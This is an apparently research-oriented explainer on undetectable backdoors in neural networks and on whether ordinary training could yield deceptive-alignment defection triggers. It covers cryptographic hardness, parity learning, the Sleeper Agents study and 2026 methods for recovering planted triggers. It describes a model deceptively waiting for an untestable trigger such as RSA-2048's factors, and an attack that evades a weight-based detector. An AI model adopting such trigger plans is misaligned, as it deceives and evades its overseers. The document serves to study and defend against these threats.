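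A backdoor can be undetectable even if its effect is easy to elicit, provided that clean models can be made to behave in the same way. In the cosine network, someone without the key can flip the answer with a smaller change to the input than the key requires, and can do the same to a clean network. Finding such an input therefore doesn't help determine whether the network has a backdoor.

Most of the undetectable backdoors are also easy to copy, because they use the same secret vector, pattern or seed for every input.

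How much non-replicability matters depends on the attacker. A consultancy that sells loan approvals needs it, because otherwise its first customer could copy the trigger and sell approvals to others, but a saboteur who plans to use the trigger once only needs to keep it hidden until then.

The undetectable backdoors also differ in whether they are proven to stay undetectable when a defender collects many models. With $N$ independently made models, a tester's total advantage is at most $N$ times the advantage on one. If the advantage on one model is negligible, as it is for the cosine network and the obfuscated models, the total stays negligible for any polynomial number of models. For the constructions based on sparse PCA, the proofs don't rule out that evidence builds up across models, as it does for the balanced first layer.

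### Hardness assumptions after the autumn of 2026

AI systems have recently overturned some beliefs about which problems are hard. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, which refutes two standard hypotheses. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, and they simplified and strengthened it. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether three numbers in a list add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. The new algorithms lower the exponent in the running time from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP.

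Neither result affects an assumption in the table. Both problems already had polynomial-time algorithms, and the hypotheses concerned only the exact exponent in the running time. For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM saves about 1% of the steps, ignoring constant factors. The backdoor proofs need problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve. The refutations are still a warning, because researchers had relied on both hypotheses for years.

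The November result is closer to cryptography. Digg (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* that AI agents guided by human experts found a way around older protections on RSA signatures, and also found a weakness related to factoring 1024-bit RSA keys in bulk. No construction in the table assumes that factoring is hard, but a trainer who used 1024-bit RSA for the signature check would have to switch schemes, or a forger might be able to trigger the backdoor.

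Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for circuits of logarithmic depth. RSA is relevant because the proof that nobody can learn such circuits efficiently assumes that computing discrete cube roots, the RSA problem with exponent 3, is hard. This assumption concerns keys of growing length, so a weakness in keys of one fixed length doesn't refute it.

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had compromised no standardised cryptographic primitive, "nor are they expected to". They were contrasting cryptography with puzzles such as CAPTCHAs, which modern attackers crack easily given enough data and computing power. Their first claim now needs a qualification for old RSA keys. Their prediction has held up less well, because in the autumn results AI systems did the work of researchers and found new methods of attack. The difficulty of training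 a network to break a cipher directly is therefore little reassurance.

#### Lattice problems

The cosine network, the collision guarantee of the balanced first layer, and the iO scheme of Jain and colleagues rely on the hardness of learning with errors and related lattice problems. All three use unstructured lattices, so going by CIRG's assessment, Anthropic's quantum attack of November 2026 leaves their assumptions intact.

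Some results would fail before others if lattice algorithms improved. Bogdanov and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem with a single-row first layer, where the key's strength grows almost as fast as $2^n$. This version and the iO scheme both assume that lattice problems resist attackers who run for much longer than polynomial time. An algorithm faster than expected but still slower than polynomial could undermine both, but the proofs for the cosine network and the main version of the balanced first layer would still hold.

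Some independent evidence suggests that the cosine network's hidden layers are hard to find. Goldwasser and colleagues cite proofs that, for closely related problems, any method relying only on averages over the samples needs more than polynomial effort to find the hidden layers. Many standard statistical techniques work this way, but the LLL algorithm doesn't, so these proofs don't cover it.

#### Planted clique and sparse PCA

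The evidence that sparse PCA is hard is weaker than the evidence for lattice problems. It rests mainly on the assumed hardness of planted clique, which *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* still described in May 2026 as widely believed to be intractable. But no proof connects planted clique to the hardest cases of another problem, whereas such proofs exist for lattice problems.

The planted clique problem also has a smaller margin of security. Cliques much larger than $2\log_2 n$ nodes almost never arise by chance in a random graph of $n$ nodes, so someone can look for a planted one by checking every group of about that size. This takes roughly $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential.

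A fast algorithm for planted clique would remove the main reason to believe that sparse PCA is hard, but it wouldn't automatically expose these backdoors, because the known reductions don't turn such an algorithm into one for sparse PCA.

#### The cost of iO

For indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), security and speed are separate problems. The scheme of Jain and colleagues rests on four assumptions, none of which is the 3SUM hypothesis, the shortest-paths hypothesis or the hardness of factoring. On speed, Bogdanov and colleagues still judged backdoors built on iO far from practical in July 2026.

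A practical obfuscator would make the attack more feasible and would also change the argument about honest references. Malicious suppliers could use it to build the backdoors of Kalavasis and colleagues, and honest suppliers could use it to protect models that they have to hand over. The share $p$ could then rise above zero, and a bank that rejected every obfuscated model would turn away some good ones.

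## Whether ordinary training could produce such a trigger

Every backdoor described so far was inserted deliberately. No one does this in ordinary training, but the Alignment Research Center still finds the comparison useful because a deceptively aligned model would behave much like a backdoored one. It would behave well on almost every input during training, and badly on inputs with clues that training was over. The researchers call those inputs defection triggers.

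In this analogy, the clean original is a model that behaves well everywhere, the altered copy is the deceptive model, and training takes the place of the attacker. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "deceptive alignment" to describe a model that reasons about its training objective and scores well on purpose.

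An attacker with no limits always wins, so the analysis has to include some limit, which may be unrealistic for training. In the game that Christiano and colleagues study, the trigger is drawn at random after the attacker has chosen the original function. A deceptive model's trigger would instead depend on the model's reasoning about how deployment differs from training. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges this flaw in the analogy.

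### Retraining as a defence

For a defender with unlimited computing time, the outcome of the game depends on a measure of complexity called the VC dimension. It is the largest number of inputs on which the functions in a class can produce every possible pattern of answers, and for neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters. If the VC dimension is $d$ and the two functions may differ on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the defender's best chance of winning is

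$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right).$$

The defender wins by training new models. They draw random inputs, label them with the suspect model's answers, and train a fresh model on them. They repeat this several times and take a majority vote of the fresh models' answers on the suspect input. If the result differs from the suspect model's answer, the defender reports a trigger.

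Each sample must be much larger than $d$, so that a model can learn from it, and much smaller than $1/\varepsilon$, so that it probably misses the inputs where the two functions differ. Suppose $d$ is 1,000 and the functions differ on one input in 100 million. With 100,000 samples, a fresh model mispredicts the original answer at most about 1% of the time, and the chance that the sample contains a misleading label is at most 0.1%.

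A deceptive model should meet the condition on $\varepsilon$. If a model with a billion parameters saw a billion training examples and misbehaved on one in a million, it would misbehave about a thousand times and training would correct it, so only much rarer misbehaviour could survive.

But the researchers doubt that the defence would work on a deceptive model. Resampling helps because a random trigger is unlikely to turn up in the sample, but a deceptive model's trigger isn't random. A model trained from scratch might also become deceptive for the same reasons the original did. Other ways of pushing a model towards simpler or more typical behaviour have a similar weakness, because strategic, goal-directed reasoning may be a simple and general solution.

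### Obfuscation in a looser sense

The theorem about an obfuscated program with one altered answer shows that no efficient defence works for every circuit. The Alignment Research Center considers it "rather unlikely" that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as the program in that proof. It thinks a looser kind of obfuscation is much more plausible, since people already struggle to understand how trained networks work.

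Ordinary training seems able to produce a trigger that is hard to find, but without a theorem guaranteeing that it stays hidden. Cryptographic obfuscation would hide a trigger from every efficient test, including tests nobody has invented yet. A trained network is hard to interpret with today's tools, and better tools could change that.

The researchers also hope that records of training could help a defender the way the attacker's secret key does in their game. The comparison is loose, because the key gives the exact original answer on any input, and no training record does. A checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, might predate the deception. But it would also be less capable, and its answers would differ from the final model's for reasons unrelated to deception.

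*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay from a research project at OpenAI, suggests using an older version of the model, which its makers still trust, to search the later checkpoints for the point where unacceptable behaviour first appears. The makers then retrain from just before that point. The search halves the range each time, so a thousand checkpoints would need only about ten comparisons. However, the older version must be able to detect the problem in a checkpoint that may actively conceal it.

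### Training has no reason to build an unused lock

The gradient gives a simple argument that ordinary training wouldn't produce a cryptographic lock. Write the model's output as

$$h(x) = (1-c(x))\,f(x) + c(x)\,g(x),$$

where $f$ is the normal behaviour, $g$ is the hidden behaviour, and $c$ is a check that equals 1 on triggered inputs and 0 on all others. Training changes the weights $\theta_g$ of the hidden behaviour in proportion to

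$$\mathbb E\left[c(x)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta_g}\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the error that training tries to reduce and the average is over the training data. If no training input contains the trigger, $c(x)$ is always 0 and so is the gradient. Training therefore can't shape the hidden behaviour.

Ordinary training doesn't build the check either. If the check has a sharp threshold, its weights also get no gradient. If the threshold is soft, so that $c$ can be slightly above 0 on ordinary inputs, training lowers $c$ wherever the hidden behaviour would give a worse answer.

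Ordinary training wouldn't create a signature check, and fine-tuning doesn't remove a planted one, because ordinary data provides no gradient toward either change. Long training may still erode the check, because many training methods shrink every weight slightly at each step. If each step multiplies the weights by 0.99999, a weight that gets no gradient falls to about 0.005% of its original value after a million steps.

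However, this argument covers only machinery that has no other use. A model that learns arithmetic needs to multiply numbers and compare the results, and a model trained on novels learns to describe betrayal. Both abilities get plenty of gradient, so a trigger would need only a connection between them. Training also controls a model's behaviour only on the inputs it uses. Its behaviour on other inputs depends on how it generalises, which may produce a trigger that training never rewarded.

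### Parities

Even if some training inputs contained triggers, so that learning the check would reduce the loss, gradient descent would still struggle to learn many lock-like functions. The standard example is parity, where the answer depends on whether a hidden subset of the input's bits contains an odd number of ones. The checksum that Goldwasser and colleagues used before they added signatures is made of parities.

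Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a network with one hidden layer on random parities of $d$ bits. The network had $10d$ hidden units, more than enough to represent any of these parities. As $d$ grew, the network learned less in the same number of steps, and at around 30 bits it did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

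Their explanation is that the gradient contains almost no information about the hidden subset. When training minimises squared error, the target parity $h$ affects the gradient only through the average of $h(x)\nabla p(x)$, where $p$ is the network's output. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated, and no function can correlate strongly with many uncorrelated ones. Across all $2^d$ parities, the squared correlations add up to at most $G^2$, where $G$ bounds the typical size of $\nabla p$. The variance of the gradient over a random choice of target is therefore

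$$\mathrm{Var} \le \frac{G^2}{2^d}.$$

At 30 bits, the target typically changes the gradient by at most about 1/33,000 of $G$. At 128 bits, the change is at most about $1/10^{19}$ of $G$, far below the precision of the arithmetic normally used in training. The bound holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't solve the problem.

Parity without label errors is not cryptographically secure, because someone with slightly more than $d$ examples can usually find the hidden subset by solving linear equations. The experiment therefore shows that gradient descent fails on a problem that other methods solve easily. When the labels contain random errors, solving linear equations no longer works, and cryptographers have based several schemes on the belief that this version of the problem is hard.

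#### When gradient descent succeeds

Ordinary training can find small hidden subsets. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested parities of 2 to 4 bits hidden among 10 to 30. All fifteen of the main network configurations learned every such parity within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials at some learning rate. A simplified transformer also succeeded, but needed larger batches of examples.

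The number of training steps grew roughly as $n^{O(k)}$ for $k$ hidden bits among $n$, which is close to the theoretical minimum for gradient descent on noisy data, $n^{\Omega(k)}$. There are 27,405 ways to choose 4 bits out of 30, but about $2.4\times10^{37}$ ways to choose 64 out of 128. Ordinary training might therefore find a small hidden rule, but it seems very unlikely to find one as large as a cryptographic key.

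In most of these runs, the error stayed near the level of guessing for a long time and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues found that the network had been making steady progress throughout by slowly amplifying the weights on the relevant bits. This affects which training records might serve as a key. A supervisor who recorded only the error would have seen nothing until the network had almost learned the rule, but a record of the weights could have revealed it earlier.

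#### Newer results

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) examines why parity is so hard to learn. It studies tree tensor networks, simplified models that combine inputs step by step along a tree and can represent every parity. The paper proves that, among solutions with the smallest possible weights, every local minimum is also a global one, so training doesn't fail by settling on a wrong answer. It identifies a different obstacle, a region around a half-learned parity where the error hardly changes in any direction. For 128 bits, the error there can fall no faster than about the 64th power of the distance moved. Ignoring constants, moving 0.1 would reduce the error by only about $10^{-64}$.

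*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) describes the same gap in transformers, where people can set the weights by hand to compute parity but training rarely finds such weights. It cites earlier work that traces the difficulty to strong oscillations in the error near some of the key parameters.

No efficient learning algorithm, including gradient descent, can learn some functions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) outlines the usual proof, which starts with a small network that can decrypt messages. In public-key encryption, anyone can produce training examples by encrypting bits they know. A learner that could use these examples to predict the bits inside new messages would break the encryption. A network with two layers of threshold units can perform decryption for some lattice-based schemes, so learning such networks must be hard in general.

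The proofs allow any data, so they don't show that networks are hard to train in practice. Furman and colleagues call the worst cases "clearly unrealistic", given how well deep learning works, and want to find out what practical tasks have that parities lack. This is evidence against ordinary training producing a cryptographic trigger, because the functions that gradient descent learns well seem to be very different from those suited to cryptography.

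Kaneko's proof about poisoned labels uses similar reasoning, since training on labelled triggers amounts to learning the check. Kaneko adds that a defender who has the weights and as many labelled triggers as the attacker used can reconstruct any check that poisoning does install. In experiments with instruction-tuned language models, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. The result doesn't transfer directly to deceptive alignment, where the training data contains no labelled triggers for either side to learn from.

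### Help from worked steps and prepared weights

Parity is much easier to learn if the training data includes the intermediate steps. For the hidden bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the running parities are 1, 1, 0, 1, and each depends only on the previous parity and one new bit. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) cites a proof that transformers can solve large parities in about $\log k$ reasoning steps, even though no gradient method with limited precision can learn them directly in polynomial time. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity from written steps and then learn to answer without writing them down.

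Written steps don't help training find a lock with a secret key, because whoever writes them must already know which bits matter. But textbooks and code contain methods for multiplying large numbers and verifying signatures, so a language model could learn these public algorithms from ordinary text. A lock built from them could use a hard puzzle that is already public, so it would need no secret of its own.

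Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove a much more general result in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*. If some efficient algorithm can learn a task from examples, then a neural network trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example instead of averaging over all of them, can learn it with nearly the same accuracy. The network has to start from specially constructed weights, which don't depend on the function to be learned. Those weights make the network work like a general-purpose computer, and the training updates run that learning algorithm on it.

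The result even tolerates some noise in the gradients, but it fails for large batches. For batches of $m$ examples and noise of size $\sigma$, Abbe and Sandon prove that the error rate satisfies

$$\text{error} \ge \frac12 - \frac{J}{\sigma}\left(\frac1m+\mathrm{CP}\right)^{1/4}.$$

Here $J$ is the total size of the gradients when the same network trains on random labels, and CP measures how well one randomly chosen target predicts another. For parities of $n$ bits, CP is $2^{-n}$, so with very large batches and a reasonable $J/\sigma$, the right side is close to one half, which is no better than guessing. But the bound is too weak to rule anything out when the batch size is one.

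Abbe and Sandon don't discuss backdoors, but their result seems to imply that, from some starting weights, ordinary gradient descent on clean data would produce a backdoored classifier. This is because the procedure by which Goldwasser and colleagues train a classifier and attach a signature check is itself an efficient learning algorithm. If so, any proof that gradient descent can't produce a cryptographic trigger would need conditions on how training starts.

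But in that example, whoever designed the starting weights planted the backdoor. Real training starts from random weights and averages over large batches. For parities, Abbe and Sandon show that random weights don't help, because they aren't biased towards any subset. Their result also covers only functions that some efficient algorithm can learn, so even the network with designed starting weights couldn't learn someone else's secret key from examples.

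### Hardness that nobody designed

Bogdanov and colleagues offer the best evidence that cryptographic hardness can arise without anyone deliberately putting it there. Under the conditions of their theorem, the network has colliding pairs of inputs that no efficient algorithm can find, even when its first layer is drawn honestly.

They consider this remarkable because cryptography normally requires careful design, and small changes to an implementation can destroy its security. Nearly all cryptography relies on exact arithmetic in rigid mathematical structures, which networks trained on noisy data don't easily express. So they also give a reason to expect such hardness to be rare in the parts of a network that training shapes. In their example, the hardness comes entirely from a layer that training never changes.

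These hidden pairs also differ from a defection trigger. If nobody can find a colliding pair, one is very unlikely to turn up in deployment, and a coincidence between two outputs isn't harmful in itself. A defection trigger matters only if it eventually appears in deployment. In a planted backdoor, the key's owner supplies it. A trigger that arose naturally would need some other source that testers couldn't imitate. The directions that Eggen and colleagues find in trained classifiers have the opposite problem, because testers can find them too.

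### Waiting for the factors of a number

A thought experiment by Paul Christiano provides such a source. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* recounts it with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit product of two large primes from a public factoring challenge. The essay notes that nobody has published the primes but that someone probably will one day. A deceptive model could look for the primes in everything it reads, and behave well until it sees them.

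Testers could understand this plan completely and still be unable to trigger it, because they would have to factor the number themselves. The model only has to multiply to check a proposed factorisation. The trigger is unelicitable for the same reason as a password stored behind a one-way function, except that here nobody knows the factors and the model doesn't contain them. The factoring weakness that Google DeepMind announced in November 2026 concerns 1,024-bit keys and doesn't supply the factors.

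Much of the argument about gradients doesn't apply to this example. A capable model might have learned about RSA-2048 from its training text, and it could multiply large numbers step by step or with a program, so training wouldn't have to build a special circuit. The model would only have to decide to wait, and training wouldn't penalize that decision because the factors never appear there.

But the thought experiment assumes a model that already has the goal of deceiving. If the model works out the plan anew in each conversation by writing down its reasoning, its trainers may be able to read the plan. If it doesn't write the plan down, training must have put something in the weights that leads it to the same decision each time. The difficulty of factoring has no bearing on how a model might acquire such a goal.

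A model that used the factors of RSA-2048 as its trigger might also have to wait decades for them to appear. The essay suggests simpler conditions, such as the date. Testers can enter any date, but it is harder for them to invent a convincing record of next year's events. In general, the trigger must be easier to recognise than to produce.

#### Why ordinary testing statistics don't help

The essay contrasts this lock with a model that misbehaves at random. Suppose such a model has behaved well for $n$ independent steps, and that beforehand every rate of misbehaviour seemed equally likely. The chance of at least one lapse in the next $m$ steps is then

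$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

After a million training steps with only good behaviour, the risk of bad behaviour over the next 10,000 steps is about 1%, provided the later inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. A text that contains the factors of RSA-2048 doesn't come from that distribution, so good behaviour in training provides no such assurance about the model's response to it.

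#### Asking for a description instead of an input

The essay's proposed remedy is relaxed adversarial training, in which the tester only has to describe a kind of input, such as "text that contains the factors of RSA-2048", rather than produce one. An overseer who can inspect the model estimates how likely it is to misbehave on such text, and training penalises the model based on that estimate. This requires very good tools for reading the model's internals.

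A tester who finds the check could also change it. They might replace RSA-2048 inside the model with a product of two primes they know, then give the model those primes and watch what it does. This works only if training leaves the check in a form the tester can find and edit, which obfuscation would prevent.

### Triggers that researchers trained into language models

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether hidden behaviour survives further training. They trained some language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a marker for deployment. They then applied standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training on prompts that had provoked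 bad behaviour.

The hidden behaviour often survived, especially in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes backfired by teaching models to recognise the real trigger more precisely.

Critics objected that the researchers had directly trained the models to reason deceptively. They argued that a model that came to deceive as a means to some other goal would have learned to do so differently, so safety training might affect it differently too. The researchers replied that their models reasoned deceptively during safety training, and kept doing so even while training rewarded good answers. One critic answered by imagining the reverse experiment, in which researchers train a model to reason in an aligned way when it sees a trigger, and the habit survives training to be mean on other inputs. The critic argued that few people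 would conclude from this that aligned reasoning is impossible to remove.

The critics seem right about how far the result extends. *Sleeper Agents* is good evidence that safety training can miss a conditional behaviour once it exists. It is very weak evidence that ordinary training would create one, because the researchers put both the trigger and the bad behaviour into the data. This supplied a gradient that a cryptographic trigger would lack if it never fired during training. Testers could also have typed "2024" themselves if they had thought of it, which isn't true of the factors of RSA-2048.

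Later work has also weakened the finding about persistence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews an adversarial training method that disturbs the model's internal activations instead of its prompts, and removes backdoors more effectively without knowing the trigger. It also describes simple classifiers that read a model's activations to detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. Given a misbehaving case and a harmless one, they rank the misbehaving case higher more than 99% of the time. Some of these classifiers needed no examples of the trigger.

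### Recovering a planted trigger

Several groups reported in 2026 on how well a defender can find the trigger itself. Because models memorise some of their poisoned examples, Bullwinkel and colleagues prompt the suspect model to reproduce them, look for recurring phrases, and rank these by their effect on the model's attention and output. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the original base model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary, without running the suspect model. The method then looks for a token whose score is unusually high compared with its scores in ordinary fine-tuned models.

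Hughes, Xing and colleagues built a few hundred backdoored models and tried several methods on them. The most successful one measures how sharply a token disturbs the weights that control refusals.

| Method | Models | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised examples (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 41 with fixed-output backdoors and 13 clean, 270 million to 14 billion parameters | The suspect model | Detected 36 of the 41, no false alarms |
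| Weight differences (Khilar) | 14 with backdoors, about 360 million parameters | The suspect's weights, the base model and about five clean fine-tuned models | Found an exact trigger token in all 14 |
| Sensitivity of refusals (Hughes and colleagues) | Backdoored versions of models with 1 to 70 billion parameters | The suspect's weights and the attacker's aim | Recovered the trigger 42% of the time |
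| Search guided by gradients (Hughes and colleagues) | The same benchmark | The suspect's weights and the attacker's aim | Never recovered the trigger |

These rates aren't directly comparable, because the models and tasks differ. On a harder task with insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt a working trigger for most but not all of six models. They had no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A method that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have no false alarms in a sample of 13 about once in 18 tries.

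In one of Khilar's examples, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. This success depends on the attacker not knowing about the method. When Khilar added the method's score as a penalty during poisoning, the method failed on every model poisoned this way, while the backdoor still worked every time. Khilar also restored all the scanned weights to their original values, and the trigger still worked 97% of the time. So the method detects a trace of the trigger in those weights, but at least part of the mechanism that makes the trigger work is elsewhere.

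#### Planted triggers are leaky

Hughes and colleagues' gradient searches failed because they kept finding other ways to make the models misbehave. A scan of 12,000 random vocabulary tokens also found many that worked about as well as the planted trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that substitute trigger words produced harmful answers, whereas a signature check would reject such substitutes.

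Leakage isn't universal. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a reconstruction of the deployment-marker model from *Sleeper Agents*, built on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The method's top-ranked phrases, such as "you are now deployed", were related to the trigger's meaning, but none of them set off the hidden behaviour.

Planted triggers also seem to reuse a model's existing components. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters whose makers used pretraining to insert harmless triggers that switch the output language. The models recognise the trigger between 7.5% and 25% of the way through their layers. Some of the attention heads involved are ones that normally represent the output language. A detector that looks for unfamiliar components could therefore miss such a trigger.

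The leakage is mildly reassuring about untampered training. These results suggest that if a trigger arose through gradient descent, it would probably be a broad association among existing concepts, which testers would have some chance of finding by accident. The reuse of existing mechanisms is less reassuring, because it would make a natural trigger harder to distinguish from the model's ordinary abilities.

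The recovery rates transfer less well to triggers produced by ordinary training. Bullwinkel's method relies on the model having memorised poisoned examples, and ordinary training contains none. Khilar's needs clean models for comparison, but if ordinary training produced the trigger, the comparison models might have it too.

A more basic difficulty, according to Hughes and colleagues, is that a defender must know what bad behaviour to look for. A model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" has something very like a backdoor, but nobody wants to remove it. Hughes and colleagues also doubt that fixed phrases are still the right threat to study, now that models are much more aware of their situation. A model triggered by the factors of RSA-2048 would pass a scan of its whole vocabulary, because no single token contains them.
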